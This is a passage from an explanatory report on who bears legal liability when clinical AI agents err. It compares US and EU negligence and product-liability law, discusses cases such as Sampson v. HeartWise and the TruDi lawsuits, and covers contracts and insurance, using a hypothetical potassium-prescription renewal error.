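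To prove causation, the patient would also have to show that the physician would have accepted the AI's answer. That would be difficult because access to AI made little difference to physicians' scores in the trial by Goh and colleagues or to treatment failures in the Kenyan clinics.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in 2019 that a duty to follow AI would be harmful even if the evidence improved, because physicians who defer to software for fear of lawsuits will lose the skills needed to notice when it gets worse. The respectable-minority rule may prevent this for a while by protecting physicians who work without AI. The investor Reid Hoffman has suggested that failing to seek a second opinion from AI could one day be malpractice. *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did*, an opinion article in The American Bazaar, objects that doctors are coming to be expected to use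 AI before the evidence supports it.

A physician who ignores a specific warning from an AI system is much more exposed to a negligence claim than one who never consulted AI, because the warning is evidence of what the physician knew or should have looked into. This is true even if the standard of care did not require using the software.

### A hospital's duty to choose, test and monitor

A hospital can be negligent even if no physician was. American courts already require hospitals to check doctors' competence before letting them practise, and *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* reports that some legal experts would extend this duty to AI. It gives the example of a system that recommends treatment for high blood pressure and was trained mostly on data from young, healthy people. A hospital with mostly elderly patients could be liable for using it unchanged, because guidelines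 suggest that older adults may need different treatment thresholds.

The law is unclear about how much checking hospitals must do. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a patient sued a hospital over defective jaw implants that the treating physician had selected. The New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to make the hospital strictly liable, but left open whether it had been negligent in failing to investigate the implants. The court thought a duty to investigate would be unwise if it added cost while merely repeating the FDA's work. That argument is weaker for AI tools the FDA has never reviewed, though a small hospital may also know least about those tools.

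Lack of expertise would be a poor excuse in the potassium case. Before using the agent, the hospital could have tested it on a few invented charts with old potassium results, which requires no knowledge of how the model works. After that, a monthly count of renewals that lacked a recent blood test would have revealed the problem. A patient could argue that a reasonable hospital would have run these checks because they take little time or money.

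Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, advises hospitals to monitor the riskiest tools most closely and to record exactly which version they use, according to Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024). Mello also says that a poor model nobody can understand may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to explain, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the injury. She adds that tools that keep a person involved may bring hospitals and clinicians more liability, because the error can be traced to how that person used the tool. A hospital that thought only about lawsuits might therefore choose less transparency and less human review, which would leave patients worse off.

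### When the "employee" is software

If the physician in the potassium case was negligent and employed by the hospital, the hospital is vicariously liable. Many physicians in American hospitals are independent contractors, and a hospital is not automatically liable for their negligence. The patient may still succeed against the hospital by showing that it presented the physician as its own. Courts are most willing to accept this when the patient chose the hospital rather than the doctor, as emergency department patients usually do. A patient whose renewal goes to a covering physician they don't know is in a similar position.

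Vicarious liability fits an AI agent poorly because it transfers liability for somebody's wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court also cannot easily ask whether the agent behaved as a reasonable agent would, as it does with physicians, because there is no profession of agents whose practice could set the standard.

This gap in the law may not matter much as long as a physician approves each order, because the physician's negligence can make the hospital liable. Once the agent acts alone, the patient has to prove that the hospital was negligent in choosing, testing or monitoring it, or bring a claim against the developer. Suppose a careful hospital tests its agent thoroughly and the agent still makes a mistake that would plainly be negligent if a nurse made it. The injured patient might not win compensation from the hospital, although they would have if a nurse had made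 the mistake. Replacing staff with software could therefore weaken injured patients' claims, even if fewer patients are injured.

In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, provided the hospitals have the information needed to adapt and monitor the AI. If a developer keeps that information secret, liability would shift to the developer. Courts don't have to accept this proposal, but it would give the hospital a reason to connect the laboratory's feed before an injury occurred.

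### English law

English judges decide negligence claims without a jury, so the mock-jury studies are of little use in predicting their decisions. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the doctor's actions, even if other doctors disagree. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. A doctor who rejects an AI system's unusual advice is therefore fairly safe as long as a responsible body of doctors would do the same. The physician in the potassium case might find colleagues who also approve renewals in batches, but they would struggle to give a logical reason for renewing these two drugs without a recent blood test.

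NHS hospitals are vicariously liable for the negligence of doctors they employ, so the patient would normally sue the hospital's NHS trust. English law also offers two ways to hold the hospital directly liable. In *Wilsher* (1986), judges in the Court of Appeal said that a health authority could be liable for failing to provide sufficiently skilled and experienced doctors. A patient might extend that argument to a hospital that gives its doctors too little time to check an agent's work. In *Woodland* (2013), the Supreme Court held that some institutions with a duty to vulnerable people, including hospital patients, remain liable if they give the work to a contractor who does it carelessly.

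*Woodland* might help a patient whose hospital relied on an outside company's agent, because the company's engineers, unlike its software, can be careless. No leading case has decided whether supplying an agent counts as taking over part of a patient's care or only as selling the hospital equipment. If it is only equipment, the patient must prove that the hospital itself was negligent or pursue the developer. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reported in 2020 that English courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI.

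## When the developer is liable for a defective product

Product liability depends mainly on what was wrong with the product, so the patient in the potassium case could win a claim against the developer even if the physician and the hospital did nothing wrong.

### Three kinds of defect

American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as one cracked bottle in a batch, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect is present in every unit. Under a rule that the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges and lawyers, published in 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

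The missing check on the age of test results would be a design defect, because every copy of the agent lacks it. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* notes that in many states the patient would have to show that a workable and possibly cost-effective alternative existed. Here the alternative is a rule that compares two dates and stops the renewal if the blood test is too old. Its main drawbacks are extra tests and delays. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 renewals of these two drugs a year, and the check holds up 2,000 of them for a $30 test. The tests would cost $60,000 a year. If a hospital stay costs $15,000, preventing four stays a year would cover that. These figures are invented, but expert witnesses would argue over similar ones.

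The developer could reply that doctors disagree about how often to test these patients, so it could not have chosen the limit. But a safer design could have made each hospital set a limit during installation.

A warning claim would be weaker. Alabama's rule, quoted in DRI's *Product Liability Defenses* (2019), requires a supplier to take reasonable care to inform users of a danger. A developer might well have breached that duty if it knew its agent ignored dates and told nobody. But a clear sentence in the manual might have been enough to meet the duty, even if it would have done little to help a physician who had nine seconds for each renewal.

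Copies of a program are normally identical, so manufacturing defects in software are rare. An agent's output, however, varies from run to run. Suppose the developer had told the model to check dates, and the model did so in 97 runs out of 100. A patient harmed in one of the other three could argue that the run had a manufacturing defect, like the cracked bottle, and would then not need to propose a better design. The developer would respond that the variation is part of the design and affects every copy equally. No leading American case has settled the question.

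### Obstacles in American courts

The patient may first have to show that the agent is a product. Product liability developed around physical goods, and *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* reported in 2021 that courts and legislatures had been reluctant to extend it to software developers because they wanted to promote innovation. That reluctance may be fading. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had killed himself to pursue product liability claims over Character.AI, a companion chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. This is an early ruling by one trial judge, but if other courts follow it, a patient could bring a product liability claim over a missing date check, though possibly not over a false statement in a chatbot's medical advice.

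Another obstacle is the learned intermediary rule, under which a maker meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. Courts developed the rule mainly for prescription drugs, but McConnell (2024) describes a federal decision in Alabama that applied it to medical devices. In January 2026, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026), another federal judge in Alabama ruled that the distributor of a filter implanted in a large vein had no duty to warn the patient against leaving it in too long.

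The rule defeats only claims about warnings, so it would not protect the developer from a claim that the agent should have checked dates. It also depends on a clinician weighing the warning for each patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a polio vaccine given at a mass clinic where no doctor made that judgement. A patient whose prescription renewal went straight from an agent to the pharmacy could make the same argument.

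Federal approval can block a claim under a doctrine called preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that if a medical device has passed the FDA's full premarket approval, patients generally cannot use state law to demand a different design or warning. They can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), makers get much less protection for devices that the FDA cleared because they resembled older ones, which is the usual route for medical AI. A developer whose agent never went through FDA review cannot use this defence.

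The patient must also prove that the defect caused the injury. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* contrasts two cases. In one, a court dismissed claims against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient could not show how the robot's error messages and failure had injured him. In the other, a court upheld a jury's award against a developer whose software made a catheter keep burning heart tissue. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), professor Martin Hilbert says that American courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do, but he lists proving fault inside an opaque model among the open problems.

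The patient in the potassium case can largely avoid this problem, because the missing check belongs in the ordinary software around the model. The adrenal case, in which an agent read the right blood results but misinterpreted them, would be much harder. That patient might point to a rival model that handled the same chart correctly in 95 of 100 runs, but the developer could reply that the rival does worse on other charts.

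### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

Few appeal courts have considered a developer's liability for clinical software. The Alabama Supreme Court did so in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), a case about a screening program much simpler than an AI agent.

HeartWise, a Texas company, licensed a heart-screening programme to clinics, including Isaac Health, a practice in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors. The practice's staff gave patients up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise. HeartWise's employees entered these into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal according to set protocols. No independent doctor reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

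Joshua Sampson was 29 when he had the tests in August 2015. His father had died the previous December of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. HeartWise's report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements as normal. One of the clinic's owners later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner at the clinic gave him "a clean bill of health". He collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, which had disturbed his heart's rhythm.

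His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death. She alleged that HeartWise and the clinic had committed fraud by overselling the tests, and that HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors had been negligent. She did not bring a product liability claim. The trial judge ruled for every defendant without a trial, and she appealed.

| Claim | Alabama Supreme Court's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
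| Negligence, against the clinic and doctors | Sent back to the trial court | They had never asked for judgment on it |
| Fraud, against HeartWise | Sent back to the trial court | A jury could find that HeartWise's website helped persuade Joshua Sampson to go |
| Fraud, against the clinic | Dismissal upheld | He had already arrived when he saw its sign and brochures |
| Negligence, against HeartWise | Dismissal upheld | Several reasons, set out below |

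The licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise's job was to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The court agreed that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and said HeartWise would have been responsible for entering the data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols. But Alicia Sampson had accused the company of misreading the tests and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, and the doctors were responsible for reading tests and referring patients.

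She also had no evidence that the data or the protocols were wrong. Her own cardiology expert testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said repeatedly that he was not criticising HeartWise. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but neither her complaint nor her experts had said so. Finally, the court regarded her allegations as complaints about medical care. Alabama's malpractice statute governs such complaints, and both sides agreed that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

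The developer avoided some liability partly because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Bettelheim gives this as the reason it escaped liability, but the company still faced the fraud claim, and the court left room for a negligence claim over bad protocols. A developer would take a considerable risk by relying on a similar clause to protect it from every lawsuit.

### If no physician decides

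The licence helped HeartWise because it matched what happened. Doctors received the reports and were free to order more tests. A clause reserving the final decision to a hospital would be much less convincing if the hospital's agent sent prescription renewals to the pharmacy before anyone had seen them.

The potassium case is stronger than Alicia Sampson's, even with a physician approving each order. A renewal rule that ignores the age of a blood test is much like an inaccurate protocol, which the court treated as the developer's responsibility. The patient's lawyer would have to plead that specific fault and find an expert to support it.

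The court's point about medical care could become a bigger problem as agents gain autonomy. If an agent chooses a treatment by itself, its developer may argue that any complaint about the choice concerns medical care, and that malpractice law does not cover software companies. The patient might then have no malpractice claim against anyone for that choice. The patient's best response would be to sue over the product's design, a claim the Alabama court did not have to consider. The court's ruling also does not bind courts in other states.

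### The TruDi lawsuits

Plaintiffs in two Texas lawsuits allege that AI in TruDi, a surgical device, contributed to strokes. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Integra LifeSciences bought its maker, Acclarent, in 2024.

Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi misinformed her surgeon about an instrument's position in June 2022, and that she suffered a carotid artery injury and a stroke, according to AI Incident Database's *Erin Ralph*. Donna Fernihough makes a similar allegation about a May 2023 operation, reportedly by the same surgeon. AI Incident Database's *Donna Fernihough* adds that Acclarent and Integra deny there is evidence linking the AI to the injuries. Reuters reported in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* that it could not verify the allegations.

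One of the suits alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before Acclarent added AI. If the plaintiff can prove this, she can point to the company's own earlier version as a safer alternative design. The best-known evidence for the claim is weak. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* repeats Reuters' count of eight reported malfunctions in the three years before the change and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. These counts are not adjusted for how much the system was used. Reuters also notes that such reports may be incomplete and are not meant to establish causes, and Integra says they show only that a TruDi system was in use.

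An FDA recall notice is better evidence that TruDi's software could show an instrument in the wrong place. Certain software versions displayed a curette, a scraping tool, in a different position from its real one. The notice does not establish what happened in either patient's operation, or that AI caused the discrepancy.

Patients may need information from the developer before they can decide whether to sue. Manatt's *AI Litigation Update* describes *In re Acclarent*, a 2023 Texas appeals court case in which a patient blamed an AI component for her injuries in a sinus operation. She had used a state procedure to seek evidence before filing a lawsuit, including from her surgeon and the maker of another device.

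Other suits over clinical AI rest on different legal theories. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in 2023, patients' families allege that an insurer used an algorithm from its subsidiary naviHealth to cut off rehabilitation care too early. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let claims based on the insurance contract continue but dismissed most of the others because federal Medicare law preempted them. The case may reveal how the algorithm worked, but it will not decide whether such software is a defective product.

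### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

EU legislation has settled much of what remains open in American courts. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Pure information is not a product, and free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A hospital does not become an agent's manufacturer by buying it, but it might if it builds the agent for its own use, because the definition includes people who develop a product for themselves.

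A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient does not have to propose a safer design, although evidence of one would help. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including the effects of other products connected to this one. According to the EU directive's introductory recitals, foreseeable use can include mistakes caused by lost concentration, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. A developer would therefore struggle to defend a dangerous agent by pointing to a warning in the manual or arguing that physicians should have read every chart.

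**Disclosure.** A patient who presents enough evidence for a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to hand over relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could make a trace of thousands of lines usable. If the developer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This presumption may not help the patient if the developer has already deleted the trace, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the developer's disposal.

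The patient normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but several presumptions make this easier. The developer can try to rebut each one.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the injury | A defect |
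| The product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever the patient has shown to be likely and cannot otherwise prove |

The last presumption is the most important for errors inside a model. It is the least predictable because the directive does not define "excessive difficulties". The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

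Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided the product is still under the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still send updates normally has that control. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For compensation, this largely closes Matthias's responsibility gap, because the developer pays whether or not anybody deserves blame.

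A developer may still avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. This would be hard to prove for a defect that old test results had already shown, and easier for a failure that no researcher had ever seen in a language model. Member states may restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it for most products.

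The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A patient has no claim under it if a biased agent treats them unfairly but does not injure them, and neither does a trainee who loses a job because of a wrong grade.

### Which countries are ready

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

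The delay matters to patients because one private party generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against another. An Austrian patient injured by a new agent might have to rely on the older law, which judges would interpret as far as possible in line with the directive. National rules may differ even among countries that meet the deadline. Finland and Sweden, for example, have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

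### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the Product Liability Directive. A draft published by the Council of the EU (2024) explains that the proposal would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims based on fault. These include claims against a hospital that used an AI system carelessly.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying that it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

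The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it imposes duties on companies and deployers but gives injured patients no general right to compensation. If a developer breaches the Act's safety requirements, a court could presume that its product is defective, but the requirements for AI in medical devices do not apply until August 2028. A patient who sues a hospital for choosing or supervising an agent badly must rely on national rules of evidence, which in some countries give patients little access to the hospital's records.

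### The potassium case under both systems

Suppose the patient sues the developer of an agent sold after 8 December 2026, first in an American state and then in an EU country that has adopted the directive.

| Issue | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent a product? | Unsettled for software sold on its own | Yes |
| Why is it defective? | Usually because a safer, feasible design existed | Because it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect |
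| Can the patient obtain the developer's part of the trace? | Usually, through broad pretrial discovery | Yes, if the claim is plausible and the request proportionate |
| Would a warning in the manual help the developer? | Yes, against a claim about warnings | Not much |
| Does the physician's carelessness help the developer? | Often | Not against the patient |

In both Europe and America, the patient has a good argument that the missing check was a defect. Causation would probably be the hardest issue, since the outside laboratory had found high potassium before the agent renewed the drugs. The developer could say that the patient was already becoming ill. The patient would answer that stopping the drugs at that point would have prevented the hospital stay. A European court would probably presume that the defect caused the harm, because dangerously high potassium is a typical result of renewing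 these drugs without a recent test, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. In America, the patient would have to persuade the jury that the defect caused the harm.

The two systems also divide damages differently. Suppose a patient loses 100,000 dollars or euros, and a court attributes 40% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the hospital and 20% to the physician. In American states where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient could collect 40,000 from the developer and would have to pursue the others for the rest. Under the directive, the developer owes the patient the full 100,000, and no contract can limit that liability. The developer can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital and the physician under national law.

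European patients lose much of this advantage if the hospital is at fault. Suppose the developer built the date check and the hospital switched it off to speed up renewals. The patient could argue that this was a substantial modification, which can make the hospital a manufacturer under the directive. That argument would probably fail if the developer had offered the switch as an ordinary setting and assessed its risks. The patient would then have to prove the hospital's negligence without the directive's presumptions or disclosure orders. An American patient would face the same burden of proof but could use ordinary discovery to find out who switched off the check and why.

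## How contracts and insurance move the cost of an error

After a court decides what the hospital and the developer owe a patient, their contract can shift the cost from one to the other, and an insurance policy can shift it to an insurer. Many medical practices sign AI contracts without clear answers about who pays for a clinical error, according to Medical Economics (2026).

### Four kinds of clause

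Suppliers of clinical software often disclaim any clinical purpose. AgileMD sells decision-support software to hospitals, but its *Terms of Service* provide the content for "informational purposes only" and not for diagnosis or treatment. On its website, Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions in Utah's pilot, advertises an "AI Doctor" that "does not practice medicine". A disclaimer carries more weight if it matches how the software is used, as HeartWise's licence did. A developer could hardly describe an agent that writes prescription orders as merely a source of information.

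Other terms require the user to check the product's output. The *Disclaimer* for BiliTool, a reference tool on newborn jaundice, tells users to "confirm the information in the product through independent sources". A KevinMD opinion article (2026) describes the terms of clinical AI tools as a list of the checks the vendor expects, which most clinicians click past. In the potassium case, a clause like this would oblige the physician to compare every renewal with the chart. Since the physician did not, the developer could accuse the hospital of breaking the contract and might refuse to honor any promise to pay that depended on the hospital following instructions.

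A liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* (2024), which the company has since replaced, warned users that the service was "frequently incorrect" and capped its total liability at one dollar. Another clause allowed for three months' fees if that was more, which would make little difference to users of a free chatbot. These terms were addressed to the people who might be injured, unlike a contract between a hospital and a developer. American courts often refuse to enforce such terms in medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that a hospital could not make patients give up their right to sue for negligence as a condition of admission. A company that denies providing medical care might argue that *Tunkl* does not apply to it.

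In an indemnity clause, one party promises to pay the other's losses, and the clause can favour either side. Doctronic's 2024 terms required users to indemnify the company even for injuries that resulted from its advice. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which lets the company renew prescriptions in Utah, requires it to hold two state offices harmless from claims arising from its work. That clause protects the state from having to pay, but it gives patients no extra source of compensation.

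Advisers to medical practices want developers to provide the indemnity. A lawyer quoted by Healio (2024) urged practices to "push back hard" and demand it. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* also recommends negotiating for the developer to carry adequate insurance and waive the disclaimers in its terms of use. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* acknowledges that vendors may resist a broad indemnity. NSO calls this a buyer's market, which may be true for a large hospital choosing among start-ups, but a small clinic that accepts standard terms online has little bargaining power. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's liability framework of October 2026 also targets vendors' indemnity clauses.

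### Dividing a $1 million award

Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million against a hospital and a developer jointly, so the patient can collect all of it from either one. The court finds the developer 60% at fault and the hospital 40%. The contract caps the hospital's total claims against the developer at one year's fees ($100,000). The patient collects from the hospital, which then tries to recover what it can. The table leaves out legal costs.

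| Contract terms | Hospital's final cost | Developer's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| No cap and no indemnity | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Cap, no indemnity | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Cap, with an indemnity from the developer that is subject to it | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Cap, with an indemnity from the developer that is exempt from it | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Cap, with an indemnity from the hospital to the developer | $1,000,000 | $0 |

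Because of the cap, the hospital pays $500,000 of the developer's share. If the hospital negotiates an indemnity but leaves it subject to the cap, the indemnity does not reduce what the hospital pays in this example. Even an uncapped indemnity may cover only the developer's own fault, and the hospital would then still pay $400,000.

The cap does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract. Without an indemnity, a developer that paid the patient the full $1 million could recover only the hospital's $400,000 share and would still bear $600,000, six times the cap. A cautious developer therefore also asks the hospital to indemnify it for anything above the cap.

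If the developer is bankrupt and uninsured, the hospital pays the whole $1 million whatever the contract says, because an indemnity from a bankrupt company is worth little. If the hospital cannot pay, the patient can collect the full amount from the developer, and the contract's cap does not limit that claim. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the patient bears the loss instead, and would collect only the hospital's $400,000 if the developer were bankrupt.

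### The standoff between hospitals and AI laboratories

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports a "standoff" between many health systems and the companies that build the most advanced AI models over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents". The description comes from Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, and was speaking at a conference in New York. He said that healthcare providers in most states are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool, and that health systems are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks. They also fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. The report does not identify the health systems or companies, so it is hard to judge how widespread the dispute is.

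Hospitals and AI laboratories can't easily negotiate responsibility for an agent's errors separately from control over the agent. The hospital decides which records the agent can read and how long physicians have to check its work, while the laboratory decides how the model behaves and when to replace it. Each has good reason not to cover losses caused by the other's decisions.

The laboratory also defends a liability cap on grounds of price. If a hospital pays $100,000 a year, one $1 million award would equal ten years of fees. A laboratory that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge more or refuse the riskiest uses. But a hospital cannot inspect or repair the model, and a cap weakens the laboratory's financial reason to fix faults that only it can fix.

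A hospital may buy its agent from a start-up that built it on an AI laboratory's model. Suppose the start-up gives the hospital an uncapped indemnity but can recover no more than $50,000 from the laboratory. If a fault in the model leads to a $1 million award, the start-up bears $950,000. The hospital's protection then depends on whether the start-up has that much money or insurance.

### What existing policies assume

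Malpractice policies generally cover named clinicians and institutions for errors in professional services, so they assume that a licensed person provides the care. Richard Anderson of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company points out in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that it is a crime for a person to practise medicine without a licence, yet computers already seem to be doing so. He expects patients to sue whichever physician is "somewhere in that loop". He sees a precedent in electronic health records, where lawsuits have mostly targeted the physicians and institutions that used them.

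The assumption causes little trouble while a physician approves each order. In the potassium case, the claim against the physician would be for careless approval, which is ordinary malpractice. If the agent had sent the renewal to the pharmacy by itself, the insurer could argue that no insured professional had provided the service. The law firm Covington (2023) thought traditional policies might still pay where AI risk resembled human risk, although insurers had not yet revised them for AI. The malpractice insurer ProAssurance warned in *AI in Healthcare* (2025) that policies written before AI might not be adequate. Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) reported that by October 2025 some insurers were adding special terms or separate AI cover for practices that relied heavily on these tools.

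A hospital's general liability policy covers accidents such as a visitor's fall and usually excludes professional services. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add exclusions for generative AI, using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy language for American insurers. The broadest excludes bodily injury arising from generative AI. If a hospital's agent makes an error while acting alone, the professional liability insurer could therefore refuse to pay because no professional acted, and the general liability insurer could refuse because the error involved AI. Developers can have a similar problem, because the policies that technology companies buy to cover faulty software often exclude bodily injury.

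A policy without such an exclusion may cover an AI error that nobody considered when setting the premium. The insurer Chubb expects AI incidents to lead to familiar claims, such as negligent advice or bodily injury. Its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises buyers to check their policies for gaps before renewal. The head of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, told S&P Global that traditional insurers were worried about "silently covering" a risk they did not understand. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the new exclusions suggest that insurers are worried.

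Malpractice insurance would generally not help a trainee whom an AI examiner wrongly failed, because it covers injuries to patients. A medical school may have separate insurance against claims by students, and would need to check that policy for AI exclusions.

### Cover for the agent itself

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI errors. PYMNTS's *Insurers Begin Covering AI Mishap-Related Losses* describes one launched in May 2025 at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. The start-up Armilla designed it to pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did at the insurer's first assessment. Such a policy would probably not pay out in the potassium case, because the agent had never checked the dates of blood tests and so its performance had not got worse.

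Doctronic bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI. According to Fortune (2026), the company says the policy holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor. IT Brief UK quotes its co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying, "We will take the risk." Brian Anderson sees the policy as a possible sign that technology companies will accept a share of liability. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the policy may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility.

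A liability policy normally pays only what the insured company legally owes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. If a court enforced such a disclaimer, the insurer might owe the patient nothing. Doctronic's agreement with Utah leaves patients' existing legal remedies intact. A private arbitrator, rather than a court, might decide whether the disclaimer limits those remedies, because the current version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* sends most disputes to arbitration unless the user opts out.

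Digital Diagnostics accepts liability more directly. Its LumineticsCore test examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a physician's review. The company takes responsibility for wrong results when clinics use the test as authorised, and carries malpractice insurance to cover them. A clinic is still responsible if it photographs the wrong patient or ignores a positive result. The arrangement makes commercial sense because the test is meant for clinics with no eye specialist, which would be reluctant to answer for a diagnosis they could not check.

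The company could also estimate what its promise might cost. In the trial that supported the test's 2018 authorisation, the software detected 87% of people with the disease. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the test will miss about 13 of them. A developer cannot make such a simple estimate for an agent that renews many different drugs using whatever a hospital's records contain.

### Whether insurers can make agents safer

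An insurer that pays for errors has a financial reason to prevent them. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 renewals a year and five lead to claims averaging $200,000, for an expected cost of $1 million. If checking the age of blood tests would prevent two of those claims, the insurer could charge a hospital that used the check up to $400,000 less. It could also refuse to cover a hospital that gave its physicians only nine seconds to review each renewal.

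Malpractice insurers have done something similar before. In the 1980s, American anaesthesiologists adopted standards for monitoring patients' breathing and circulation, and some insurers cut premiums for those who used the new monitors. Researchers could study thousands of closed claims from insurers to see which injuries better monitoring might have prevented.

There is no comparable collection of claims for AI agents. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello reports little sign of claims that would test an AI company's responsibility. In *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, the physician Saag asks how anyone can underwrite an algorithm. If an insurer had records of 50,000 prescription renewals and no claims, the true claim rate could still plausibly be as high as six per 100,000. At $200,000 a claim, the expected cost of 100,000 renewals could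 be anywhere from almost nothing to $1.2 million. Claims may also arrive years later, after the developer has replaced the model. One fault can injure patients at every hospital that uses the agent, so an insurer cannot count on good results at one hospital to offset losses at another.

The American Medical Association wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, Bettelheim reports, but insurers would still have to work out what to charge. They could learn something about an agent before any claims come in. Before offering cover, an insurer could test the agent on invented charts, as a careful hospital would, and require the hospital using it to share traces of errors that physicians caught.

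But premiums reflect only harm that leads to claims. If nobody traced the patient's illness to the agent, the insurer would pay nothing and have no reason to ask for a date check.

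## How regulators approve and supervise clinical agents

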